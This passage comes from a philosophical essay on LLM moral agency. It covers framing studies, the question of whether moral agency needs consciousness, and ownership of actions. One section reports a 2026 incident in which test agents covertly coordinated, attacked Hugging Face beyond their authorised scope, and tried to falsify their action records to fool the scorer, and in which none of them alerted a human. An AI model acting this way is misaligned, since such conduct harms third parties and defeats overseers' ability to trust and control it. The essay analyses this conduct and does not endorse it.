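Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, got a more favourable result. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, first in plain form and then with irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories or emotional stories from the earlier experiment. The additions often changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

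The two experiments are compatible because one measured judgements and the other lists of features. A model might still recognise the same considerations when an irrelevant story changes its verdict, in which case its receptivity would be stable but its reactivity would not. However, the experiments used different cases, and nobody has shown that the same model does both.

A stable list can also be wrong. For example, an appeals agent that never counts caring for a dying mother as an excuse would omit it from its list with or without the distracting story. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues rely on earlier studies to show that models do well on plain cases. They compare lists by converting each into numbers, which are closer together for texts with similar meanings. Zhu and Lazar used the same technique, but they warn that it can miss moral differences between similar texts, and they added a second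 check by a language model.

These favourable results are also not fully independent, because the philosopher Seth Lazar is an author of both papers, of *Beyond Verdicts* and of *Discerning What Matters*. That isn't a reason to dismiss them, especially as *Discerning What Matters* reached a more pessimistic conclusion, but it would help if other teams repeated the tests.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four models on everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits to the text changed the verdicts relatively little. Changing the story's point of view had a large effect, as did changing the format in which the models had to answer. In many cases the format affected whether a model blamed or cleared the narrator.

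A change in point of view is sometimes relevant. People tend to describe their own quarrels in a flattering way, and a sensible reader might allow for that. But if the discharge letter confirms the hospital patient's dates, they are the same whether she writes "I was in hospital" or a nurse writes "she was in hospital". And if the verdict changes depending on whether the form offers two boxes or a blank space, that change isn't a response to anything about her.

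Models can also be inconsistent when they are supposed to be reasoning within a single moral theory. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes tests that kept each scenario fixed and varied only the framing of the prompt. The models contradicted themselves at rates ranging from near zero to 78 per cent. That range is too wide to indicate how a typical model would do, but it shows that a model's agreement with a principle in one conversation is weak evidence that it will apply the principle in the next.

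### Whether the stated reasons do the work

If a model's intermediate steps cause its answer, they are a good place to look for its reasons. Providers often use the name "thinking mode" for the setting that turns on these steps. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five model families on 100 moral scenarios with this mode on and off, leaving each model's parameters unchanged.

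If the verdict changes in such a comparison, the extra writing matters, but the particular reasons in it may not, because writing more text also gives the model more computation before it answers. A sharper test edits one step of the reasoning, such as the appeals agent's statement that eleven free days were enough, and checks whether the decision changes.

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues to show that a model's explanation for a correct answer may not reflect the process that produced the answer. He concludes that we should stop expecting it to. He assumes that language models have no moral agency, and proposes to judge them by whether they behave acceptably, respond to the context, accept correction and offer sensible justifications afterwards, which he calls "sound confabulation". He illustrates this approach with a single model, ChatGPT-4o.

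This might be a workable standard for deciding whether to put a system into service, but it doesn't give the claimant what she asked for. If the agent refused her first and made up the point about the eleven days afterwards, she could refute that point without addressing the real cause of the refusal. People also invent reasons afterwards, as Haidt argued. A clerk who does so can still be held to the reason he gave, and if she refutes it, he has to find another or reverse his decision. One could test the agent the same way, by refuting its stated reason and seeing whether it reopens the case. That would show whether the reason matters from then on, even if it played no part in the original decision.

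A model's written reasoning can still be informative. Kierans and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning to find out whether it was refusing to engage with the moral arguments. They found that it was trying to answer but offering too many conclusions, so they changed the instructions, and its scores rose. The reasoning helped them predict what would improve its performance, but this is modest evidence because they could have noticed the extra conclusions in the answers themselves.

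A related question is whether models can report their own states, such as what they value or what influenced them. One simple check is to compare the principles a model states with its judgements of particular cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work of this kind. A 2024 study found gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgements, which it called "moral hypocrisy". A 2022 study found that models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Both studies tested older models, so they are weak evidence about the latest ones. If the pattern persists, though, an appeals agent's claim to value fairness would be little evidence of how it decides appeals.

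According to the same summary, researchers in work from 2025 could identify broad moral categories, such as harm and fairness, from the numbers a model computes while processing text. This suggests that models represent moral features of a case as well as producing moral vocabulary. It doesn't show that those representations control a model's decisions or that its reports about itself are based on them. To test a self-report directly, researchers need to change something inside the model and see whether the report changes to match.

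### Limits that agents recognised and crossed

Most of these experiments examine what models write about imaginary cases. According to Snoswell and colleagues, models understand morality far better than they practise it, and a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them. A case from July 2026 gives some idea of what happens when agents can act.

OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes what researchers from METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300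 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

The main model involved was one that OpenAI used internally. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than any OpenAI model in Zhu and Lazar's tests.

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task, and METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of it. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning that it had permission to attack the test's own target but not Hugging Face. Others questioned whether taking part was ethical. But these thoughts rarely changed what they did. One agent accepted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

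A few agents held back. One identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another continued the attack but avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines because of the ethical risk. A third found email credentials on a hacked system and considered using them to ask a real researcher for access to a private dataset. Before acting, it asked the other agents for their consent. One objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent appears to have dropped the idea.

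None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the records found that only three to six considered it. One decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others saw no easy way to report what they had found and didn't look for one.

The agents may have written that the attack was out of scope only because people write such things when they discuss hacking. But the agents that held back did what their reasoning recommended, which suggests that it sometimes influenced them. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions to fool the test's scoring system, but showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which makes it less likely that they wrote it for show. This evidence still doesn't prove that the reasons they wrote down were the ones that influenced their actions, since nobody reran the same agents with those reasons removed.

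The investigation can't show how often such models respect a limit. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the records cover only those that joined in the messages, not any that ignored them and kept to their tasks. The investigators used AI systems to read most of the material and warn that these systems were often unreliable. They checked only ten to thirty records for whether agents knew that they were exceeding their task. Agents told to break into one system are also under unusual pressure to break into another when they can't get in by the intended route.

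With those reservations, the records fit Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between receptivity (recognising reasons) and reactivity (acting on them). If each agent counts as another run of the same process, the one that stayed out shows that the process could act on a sufficient reason to stop. That might satisfy their lenient standard for reactivity. On Coates and Swenson's account, the agents would still be only slightly reactive if most of them would stop only after a large change in the situation. Among 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. A clerk who knew that his colleagues were wrongly rejecting appeals, and did the same because they did, would have a similar failing.

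The evidence is therefore stronger for receptivity than for reactivity. Current models can usually list the considerations that people think relevant, and in at least one large test they still did so when researchers added distractions. But their verdicts shift with framing, and some agents have knowingly crossed limits, although others held back. The department would have more reason to expect its agent to mention the patient's thirty-three days in hospital than to expect it to accept her appeal because of them.

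## Whether moral agency needs consciousness or feeling

Suppose a later version of the appeals agent passed tests of this kind. It would accept the hospital patient's appeal because she had spent thirty-three days on a ward, and would refuse it if she had spent them on holiday. Many philosophers would still deny that it was a moral agent, because it would feel nothing about her illness or anything else. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, and these philosophers think this requires phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in at least some of its states, as there is when a burnt hand hurts.

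Most arguments that moral agency requires consciousness have the same form: moral agency requires a certain ability, and that ability requires consciousness. They differ in which ability this is.

### Deliberation and moral judgement

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma argues that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong, and that both abilities require consciousness. Knowing right from wrong involves having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. He thinks people are rational agents and dogs are not because people deliberate about reasons, and, like several other philosophers, he thinks deliberation requires consciousness. It follows that a computer could be a moral agent only if it were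 conscious.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Himma supports the second by saying that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. But that concerns how others should treat an agent, and it doesn't show that an agent without feelings couldn't tell right from wrong. His description of that ability doesn't mention feeling. Researchers have also measured parts of this ability in language models, such as picking out the relevant facts, without first determining whether the models feel anything.

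Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that machines can't make moral judgements as people do, because programming a machine means giving it rules and no set of rules can capture morality. They also suggested that moral judgement has a "phenomenal quality". Talbot, Jenkins and Purves later claimed that robots lack consciousness and so can't act for reasons at all. On this view, if a robot accepted the hospital patient's appeal, her illness would not be its reason for doing so.

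Semler (2025) replies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that if the problem is that morality doesn't fit into rules, it comes from how people program machines, not from a lack of consciousness. This seems right, and the objection's claim about programming is also weaker than it was in 2015. A language model's arithmetic follows rules, but those rules aren't about illness or fairness, just as the laws governing a clerk's neurons aren't.

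### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experience. It complains about the cold and cries at sad films, but feels neither cold nor sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines such creatures giving to charity, respecting people's rights, and insulting or betraying others, all without guilt or empathy. She thinks that algorithms already resemble them in some of the tasks they perform. Her central argument runs as follows:

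1. A being that feels nothing can't value anything.
2. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
3. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz uses "feeling" to mean sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain. This is narrower than consciousness, since a being might be able to see colours without enjoying or disliking anything.

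To support the first two premises, Véliz imagines a zombie standing on someone's foot. The person asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it does. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the person's reason if it has never felt pain. When people consider hurting someone, they remember what being hurt is like and may flinch at the thought. Like Hume, she holds that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. An unfeeling machine could at most have a list of "values" with a number beside each. On this view, the appeals agent might give thirty-three days in hospital a high number, but the patient's illness would not matter to it.

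Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm, only program it. In her view, a killer robot can't become a pacifist after thinking about its victims, and a program that targets poor people with advertisements for worthless degrees can't resign in disgust. Her claim is too strong for current systems, since a few of the agents in the July 2026 attack held back on ethical grounds. It also doesn't support her conclusion about feeling. A moral zombie behaves exactly as people do, so it could resign in protest. If algorithms can't, something other than their lack of feeling must explain why.

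The same is true of Véliz's warning about substitutes for morality. A program designed to avoid making people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, would not vaccinate children. Programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but Véliz expects such programs to fail in situations nobody foresaw. Her example shows the danger of a crude rule, and an unimaginative official with ordinary feelings might follow the same rule.

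### Schönecker on the feeling of respect

Kant might seem an unlikely ally for Véliz, since he denied moral worth to actions done only out of sympathy. But Dieter Schönecker, in his own chapter of Kim and Schönecker's collection, finds in Kant an argument that computers can't have practical reason, the capacity to will and act on moral principles:

1. Beings whose wishes can conflict with morality experience the moral law as a command.
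2. They know that the command binds them through a feeling, which Kant calls respect.
3. To have a feeling, there must be something it is like to have it.
4. There is nothing it is like to be a computer.
5. Therefore, a computer can't understand that it has a duty.

Schönecker thinks that reason, not feeling, determines what our duties are, and he accepts that a machine might run Kant's test on a maxim. But in his view, when the clerk concludes that he ought to hear the appeal, he recognises this as binding on him through the feeling of respect.

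Schönecker supports the third premise with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Similarly, a complete description of the clerk's brain would not tell anyone what respect feels like.

Kant's own theory creates a difficulty for this argument. He held that God has a "holy will", which has no wishes contrary to morality, so it never experiences the moral law as a command and acts morally without the feeling of respect. Perhaps a computer that always followed the moral law would be like that. Schönecker answers that computers have no will at all, because willing is always directed at something and the states of a computer are not. He notes that this is highly disputed. If he is right, though, computers are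 not moral agents because they lack a will, and the argument no longer depends on feeling.

The fourth premise is also a judgement about what is likely. Schönecker admits that if minds developed out of unconscious matter, one might also develop out of a computer. He thinks this is very improbable, and sees no more reason to credit a computer with a mind than to credit a sewing machine with one. Véliz can't prove that algorithms feel nothing either, but places the burden of proof on anyone who claims they do.

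### Semler's four capacities

Semler imagines a team that can give a robot any ability except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the robot could still have the four main capacities that moral agency requires. It would need access consciousness, which means that information in one part of the system is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. But having that information wouldn't need to feel like anything.

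**Action.** On the standard theory, an agent acts intentionally when it does something because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these need not involve feeling. Believing that Switzerland is a country feels like nothing, even if the belief leads someone to pack her passport. A teacher may want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. These states count as beliefs and desires because of how they combine to produce behaviour. This is the most secure step in Semler's argument, and it fits List's account of free will, which doesn't mention feeling either.

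**Moral concepts.** Semler holds that having a concept means being able to use it correctly and flexibly. An agent with moral concepts could at least distinguish a moral rule, such as a ban on lying, from a convention, such as which colour of ink to use. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argued that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compared an unfeeling agent to a blind person who identifies colours with a device but can't grasp how they affect people's moods. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red, and can learn both that blue calms people and why. She adds that Mary also had the concept of red before leaving her room. Schönecker could agree, since his argument requires only that Mary lacked some knowledge.

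Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and adjusting one's decision to them. In her example, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He might notice the danger without counting it as a reason against the short route. An agent that feels nothing could count the danger as a reason if it believed that injuring people was wrong and wanted to do what was right.

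Véliz thinks that an agent must also "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler answers that if someone's moral decisions changed appropriately with the facts, we would not call her unresponsive to reasons, even after learning that feelings had played no part in them. Feelings can also make an agent worse at responding to reasons, as the clerk's irritation with a rude claimant does.

A person who looked up every answer in a moral rulebook might respond to reasons without understanding them. Semler thinks moral understanding takes reasoning but no feeling. Semler describes it using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. For example, an official who understands why illness excuses a late appeal can work out whether sitting with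 a dying mother does too.

Critics cite psychopaths as evidence that moral agency requires feeling. Psychopaths can often tell what others feel without sharing those feelings, and they show no guilt. Véliz mentions research suggesting that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But Semler suggests that psychopaths may understand morality and ignore it, which would still make them moral agents, though bad ones. If they aren't moral agents, that may be because they have difficulty governing themselves by reasons. Psychopaths also feel pleasure and pain, so they aren't evidence of what a being that felt nothing would understand.

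### Understanding pain without having felt it

Pain is the hardest case for Semler. She distinguishes between the concept of pain that people gain by feeling it and the concept they use to think about other people's pain. An agent that had never felt anything could have the second concept. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain affects how they behave, and that causing pain is bad. Semler thinks this would be enough for the agent to know its obligations.

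She points out that people often understand experiences they have not had. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we can't imagine what that is like for it. Someone who has only been sad would be wrong to think that sadness taught her what depression is like.

But everyone in these examples has felt something. Véliz accepts that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because that person has some idea of what pain is. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without any experience, and that she hasn't shown it to be possible. She challenges her opponents to say why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt some pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

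Her opponents could answer the first part of this challenge by comparing the appeals agent with a human clerk. Asked why it matters that a sick woman has no money, either could say that she may go hungry, that hunger is painful and that pain is bad because it hurts. But the clerk knows from experience what "it hurts" means, while the agent relies on what people have written. The agent is like an official posted abroad who has learned that showing the soles of his shoes is a grave insult there. He can avoid giving the insult, and even explain the custom to newcomers, without seeing what is so bad about showing his soles.

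But if the official puts his feet on the desk to humiliate a visitor, never having felt this insult himself does not excuse him. He knew that the visitor would mind, and he could have kept his feet on the floor. So a person can apparently be answerable for a wrong without fully understanding why it matters. The comparison isn't perfect, since the official has presumably been insulted in other ways, while an unfeeling agent would have no experience to draw on. Still, it suggests that responsibility may not require feeling, even if Véliz is right that full understanding does.

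Some wrongs also have little to do with pain. If the department sends its decision to the wrong address, penalising the claimant for the delay is unfair whether or not she suffers. An agent without feelings might therefore understand unfairness better than it understands cruelty.

### Motivation and the charge of changing the subject

Véliz argues that an agent without feelings might have no motive to act morally, even if it understood morality. Semler replies that if only feelings could motivate people, people would always act for their own pleasure, which most philosophers deny. This doesn't answer Véliz, because a feeling can move someone to act without being the purpose of the act. A mother may run into the road out of fear for her child, but she does it for the child's sake, not to get rid of the fear.

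Semler's other reply is better. If a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, an unfeeling agent could desire that other people do well. It might even have more desires about other people than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying selfish desires. Véliz would not count such a state as caring. She says describing algorithms as having "drives" is only a manner of speaking, because they feel no pull towards anything.

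Some critics may object that what Semler calls moral agency is something simpler. She answers that her agent fits the definition she began with because it acts intentionally, has beliefs about right and wrong, and acts on moral reasons that it understands. She adds that counting only conscious intentional actions may exclude many things that people do without awareness, such as pressing the brake while driving. But a critic can require that an agent be capable of consciousness without requiring that each of its actions be conscious. Semler herself distinguishes in this way between having the capacity for moral agency and exercising it.

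She also accepts that people who base responsibility on emotions, as Strawson did, will not be persuaded. She claims that the burden of proof is now on everyone else to say which capacity the unfeeling agent lacks, or why it doesn't have one of the four in the right way.

### Owing duties without being owed any

Philosophers call a being a moral patient if others owe it moral concern for its own sake. Babies are moral patients but not yet moral agents. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Semler notes that this assumption is false if moral patients must be conscious and moral agents need not be. The appeals agent could then owe the hospital patient a fair hearing even though nobody owed the agent anything, and the department could delete the agent without wronging it.

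If the agent really can't be harmed or wronged, it has no grounds for complaint, even though this may seem like servitude. Babies are owed duties but owe none, so one would need a further argument to show that an agent can't owe duties without being owed any.

One such argument is that moral agents are owed something because they can decide for themselves. Véliz says we must ask people's consent, for example before a medical procedure, because they can choose their own values and live by them. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, describes an imagined agent called Artemis who forms accurate and coherent judgements about what matters and responds to them appropriately. If an agent with Artemis's abilities felt nothing, Véliz's reason for asking consent would still seem to apply to it. Semler also mentions views on which unconscious agents would have some moral status. A defender of the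 consciousness requirement could reply that only a being with feelings can have values of its own, which returns to the first premise of Véliz's argument.

### What the dispute turns on

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Levy reached a conclusion like Semler's with a shorter argument, which Madva sets out in steps in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019). Zombies lack phenomenal consciousness, but they can do everything we can, including deliberating and controlling themselves. We can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility. Zombies can therefore do it too, so phenomenal consciousness isn't necessary for moral responsibility.

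Madva objects that Levy assumes what he needs to prove when he says zombies can do everything we can. A follower of Strawson will say that responsible agents must be able to feel resentment, gratitude and guilt, and that zombies can't. A zombie might shout that it will never forgive you, but it would not be angry. Véliz's argument has the opposite problem. Someone who defines valuing by the part it plays in producing behaviour will say that the zombie that lifts its foot does value the other person's comfort. Madva thinks it is hard to keep such arguments from becoming circular or ending in conflicting intuitions.

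The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether feeling is part of valuing something or only how human beings do it. Imagining zombies can't settle this, because each side describes the zombie in its own terms. People can also disagree about what responsibility involves. Semler's four capacities seem close to what answerability requires, since an agent that had them could understand the claimant's objection and withdraw its refusal. They seem less adequate if being responsible means being open to resentment.

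Researchers can also test whether a lack of feeling affects how real machines behave. Philosophers define a zombie as matching people in all its behaviour, but a real system that feels nothing might overlook reasons that people notice because they have suffered themselves. In the ten versions of the late appeal, the agent recognised the claimant's own misfortunes but missed her dying mother and critically ill son. If such systems kept missing reasons like these however their developers trained them, that would be some evidence that feeling contributes something to moral judgement that is hard to replace.

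## What makes an action the agent's own

On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, an agent can respond well to reasons and still not be responsible, because the process behind its action must also be its own. Suppose someone secretly alters a clerk's brain overnight so that he gives illness less weight. The next morning he refuses the hospital patient's appeal. He has read the file and would have accepted a stronger excuse, so he responds to reasons about as well as many officials do. But he weighs them this way because someone altered his brain.

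### Taking responsibility

In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza say that an agent makes a process its own by taking responsibility for it. This has three requirements:

- The agent sees itself as a source of effects, so it believes that its choices change what happens.
- It accepts that it is a fair target of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, for how it acts.
- It holds both beliefs on the basis of evidence.

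Children usually come to meet these requirements as they grow up. A girl pushes a glass off the table, sees it break and hears her father complain, and after many such episodes she has good evidence that she makes things happen and that people mind what she does. Once she has taken responsibility for her ordinary way of deciding, she doesn't have to take it again before each action she decides on in that way. The altered clerk took responsibility for his old way of weighing excuses, not for the new one. A manipulator can't get round this by also planting the belief "I am responsible", because the belief has to be based on evidence.

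Under this condition, a clerk who had read about determinism and sincerely concluded that nobody is ever a fair target of resentment would not own his decisions. Yet a claimant could still reasonably ask him why he refused her claim. The condition therefore seems better suited to accountability than to answerability, which may require only that he accept that he owes her reasons.

The appeals agent could write "I take responsibility for this decision". If its developers had rewarded sentences like that, it would write them regardless of how its refusals affected people. To meet the requirement of evidence, it would have to find out what happened after its letters went out, for example that a tribunal overturned one refusal and that another claimant lost her home. Its view of its own part in these outcomes would also have to depend on what it found. The department's set-up does not give it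 this information.

### Plum, Beth and Ernie

The philosopher Derk Pereboom used four cases to argue that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world. In each, a man called Plum deliberates and then kills White for selfish reasons, and he could have responded to some moral reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's reasoning at the time of the killing. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he had an ordinary upbringing, and the past and the laws of nature determined how he turned out. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no case differs from the next in a way that matters. He says it makes no difference whether the programming happened seconds or decades before the killing.

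*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen 2023) discusses two well-known cases from Mele alongside Pereboom's. In the first, Beth is a philosopher with a full life outside work. Her dean wants her to be more like Ann, who works all the time and loves it, so he has scientists secretly give Beth Ann's values. In the second, a goddess-like being called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the state of the universe to assemble a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man who will decide to bring that event about.

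Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold that only what a person is like now matters, so Beth is responsible if Ann is. Mele thinks Beth's history makes the difference. Fischer denies that Plum is responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him as an adult, because the process that leads to the killing isn't his own. But when they program Plum at the start of his life, or when Diana makes Ernie, there is no earlier way of deciding to override. Ernie can come to own his decisions on the same evidence as any other child, such as being scolded for breaking a glass. Fischer adds that Ernie would be the same man if Diana had assembled that zygote by accident, so it's hard to see why her plan should excuse him.

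Fischer's position seems the most plausible of these for deciding whom to ask for reasons. It doesn't answer Pereboom's objection that Ernie had no more say in his character than the manipulated Plum had in his, although the same is true of everyone else.

### Training, manipulation and upbringing

A model's initial training doesn't override any values, because the model has none yet, so it is closer to Diana's act than to what the scientists did to Beth. Later training can be more like Beth's case. If a system had accepted hospital cases for a year and its developer then retrained it to refuse them, the new leaning would replace an old one.

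Training also differs from upbringing. Developers can return a system to last week's state and try a different reward, or train a thousand copies and keep the best, but parents can't do either with a child. Children also have appetites and friends their parents didn't choose, and they often reject what their parents taught them. Gudmunsen discusses the philosopher Bartek Chomanski's example of artificial servants, whose makers give them a desire to serve so strong that only one career is effectively open to them. Parents who instilled such a desire in a child would be indoctrinating her.

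In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, the goddess Diana designs a zygote so that the person it becomes will perform a particular act decades later. Developers have much less control over a model. They reward certain outputs and often discover only later what else it has learned. Training is therefore not quite like manipulation or upbringing. It is closer to manipulation the more narrowly the developers fixed the system's conduct, and closer to upbringing if the system can criticise what they taught it.

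Gudmunsen is more pessimistic. He proposes that an agent isn't responsible for an action if another agent's action was its "causal source". He takes the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define it as the earlier cause most reliably connected with the action across different circumstances. If I decide to go home and go, the source is normally my decision, but if a kidnapper would have taken me home whatever I decided, it is the kidnapper.

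Gudmunsen thinks only other agents can threaten an agent's responsibility, because a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes still seems responsible, even if the pothole was the more reliable cause. Gudmunsen concludes that no present artificial system is responsible, since its designers are the source of most of what it does. This conclusion does not apply to humans, because other people are the source of only some of their actions, while evolution gave them many of their drives, such as the desire for sugar and salt. He thinks engineers might create responsible agents by letting them evolve with little interference. Aiming to build an autonomous agent would not be enough, in his view, because the designer would still have chosen its brain and eyes.

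This proposal has an odd result in a variation on Beth's case. Suppose a strange electrical field, rather than a team of scientists, gives her Ann's values. Gudmunsen accepts that she is still autonomous, unless somebody arranged the field. But the change to her is the same either way, and she could defend or revise her new values equally well.

It's also doubtful that his test gives the verdict he expects on systems that learn. Suppose the appeals agent would have refused the hospital patient whichever of many choices its developers had made, but would have accepted her appeal if it had judged eleven free days too short. How it weighed the eleven days would then be more reliably connected with the refusal than anything the developers did. Gudmunsen could reply that the developers might have trained it to weigh the days differently, but the clerk's parents and managers might also have taught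 him to weigh them differently.

### A machine that borrows its morality

Gudmunsen illustrates another reason for doubt with an imaginary Moral Decision Machine. Its designers record hundreds of years of human moral decisions and the facts of each situation. The machine observes its own situation, finds a past one that matches in every relevant respect, and does what the person did. In a hostage siege, it might copy a patient negotiator. If the hostage-taker refused to surrender, it would look for a new match and might suddenly copy an aggressive negotiator who stormed the building.

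Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds to moral reasons adequately, if erratically, because it does what competent people did in response to the same facts. But it always defers to those people. Philosophers who distrust moral deference often discuss Alison Hills's example of Eleanor, who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend tells her so. Hills thinks Eleanor lacks understanding. Others say that it's hard to know whose moral judgement to trust, or that borrowed beliefs don't express who a person is. Gudmunsen thinks only the last objection counts against the machine, which isn't autonomous or responsible because its actions come from other people's values.

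He suggests that many real systems defer too, including those trained on human feedback and perhaps those that learn from human text. He compares language models to the machine because, in his description, they search large databases for matches. But a trained model doesn't normally search its training text when it answers, and it can rule on a case that nobody has decided before.

Learning from others also differs from deferring to them. In the strongest kind of deference, as Hills describes it, someone believes a claim because another person made it, whatever other evidence she has. To test whether the appeals agent defers in this way, one could give it past rulings that all refused hospital patients, along with a good argument that those rulings were unfair. It would be deferring if it followed the rulings regardless. But if it could reject them because of the argument, and not because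 the argument came last or from an official, it would have made some of what it learned its own.

### Whether building such an agent would wrong it

Building an agent that governs itself might be wrong. Kant held that we must never treat rational beings merely as means to our ends. Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that people who built a machine that was rational and free in Kant's sense would be treating it that way, and so would breach the ethics they meant it to follow. White replies to this argument in *Autonomous Reboot*.

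Tonkens also thought that engineers don't really want a free machine. They want one that always acts ethically, but a free agent must be able to act immorally. A machine that only followed its programmed rules would be reliable but not free, like a military robot that can't hold its fire when it receives a sound order to shoot. A free machine would also deserve the respect and rights of a member of the moral community, which Tonkens assumed its makers would not want to grant.

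White accepts much of this description but rejects the conclusion. He compares engineers to parents, who may have to answer both for what their children do and for mistreating them, and he claims that Kant's ethics requires us to create fully autonomous machines. That is a much stronger claim than he needs to answer Tonkens. People can have children partly to help on the farm or to carry on the family name and still respect them for their own sake. Whether the makers breach Kant's rule depends on how they treat the agent once it exists. The department would breach it if it owned a self-governing agent and made it decide appeals all day with no way to refuse.

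Tonkens's charge also doesn't show that a designed agent can't own its actions. The charge applies only if such an agent can own them, because Kant's prohibition on treating someone merely as a means doesn't cover tools.

### Knowing that the action is mine

The ownership condition requires an agent to see *itself* as a source of effects, which may be harder for a machine than it sounds. *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* (Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, 2021) looks for the condition of responsibility that would be hardest for an artificial system to meet.

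They understand control as responsiveness to reasons, and they find no barrier in principle to a machine having it. A machine doesn't need a special detector for people in need, because it can notice someone shouting and waving in the water, as we do. They also find no such barrier to a machine having most of the knowledge a responsible agent needs. Such an agent must be aware of its action's consequences, of whether the action is right or wrong, and, if it acts wrongly, of at least one permissible alternative. A machine can represent all of these and use them to guide what it does without needing phenomenal consciousness.

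The agent must also be aware of the action as its own. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine a substance that changes the colour of people's noses if they have COVID-19. Marta takes it, misreads her reflection because of the light, and sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19 but not that she herself is, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller would not hold her responsible.

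Adding more facts doesn't fill this gap. In another example, adapted from David Lewis, the Star Wars robots C3PO and R2D2 know every fact about the place they are in, including that C3PO is speaking and R2D2 is beeping. C3PO could know all this and still not know "I am C3PO". Philosophers call the missing kind of thought a first-person, or *de se*, representation. Some think it depends on conscious experience. Sebastián has argued elsewhere that it comes from the way living things maintain themselves, which a machine might also do. A few philosophers deny that it is a special kind of representation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say that if those philosophers are right, this reason for denying that machines can be responsible no longer holds.

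This problem has practical consequences for the appeals agent. Suppose two copies of it share a log containing the entry "Copy 2 has misread a discharge letter and must stop." Both copies can understand the entry, but only copy 2 should stop. Engineers could add the line "You are copy 2" to its instructions. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller would say that having a name isn't enough, since Marta has one too. But if copy 2 then stopped its own work, reopened the ruling it had written and left the other copy's rulings alone, the line would do much of what "I" does for a person. Whether that amounts to first-person awareness depends on which theory of such awareness is correct.

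One objection is that designers, not machines, are the source of what machines do. One reply is that philosophers raise similar doubts about people, and that a modest freedom from the designers' control is enough for responsibility.

### Which part of the system would be the owner

When Marta says "I", she clearly means herself, but it's much less clear what the word refers to in a letter from the appeals agent. Suppose that after the agent refuses the hospital patient's appeal, the department replaces the agent's model with a newer one and rewrites its instructions, but keeps its case records. A month after the refusal, the patient writes to ask, "Why did you refuse my appeal?" "You" could mean at least four things.

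| Candidate | Part in the refusal | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights (the numerical values that training fixed) | Supplied the general leanings behind the decision | In storage or deleted |
| One running copy | Worked through her file and produced the decision | Ended when it finished the file |
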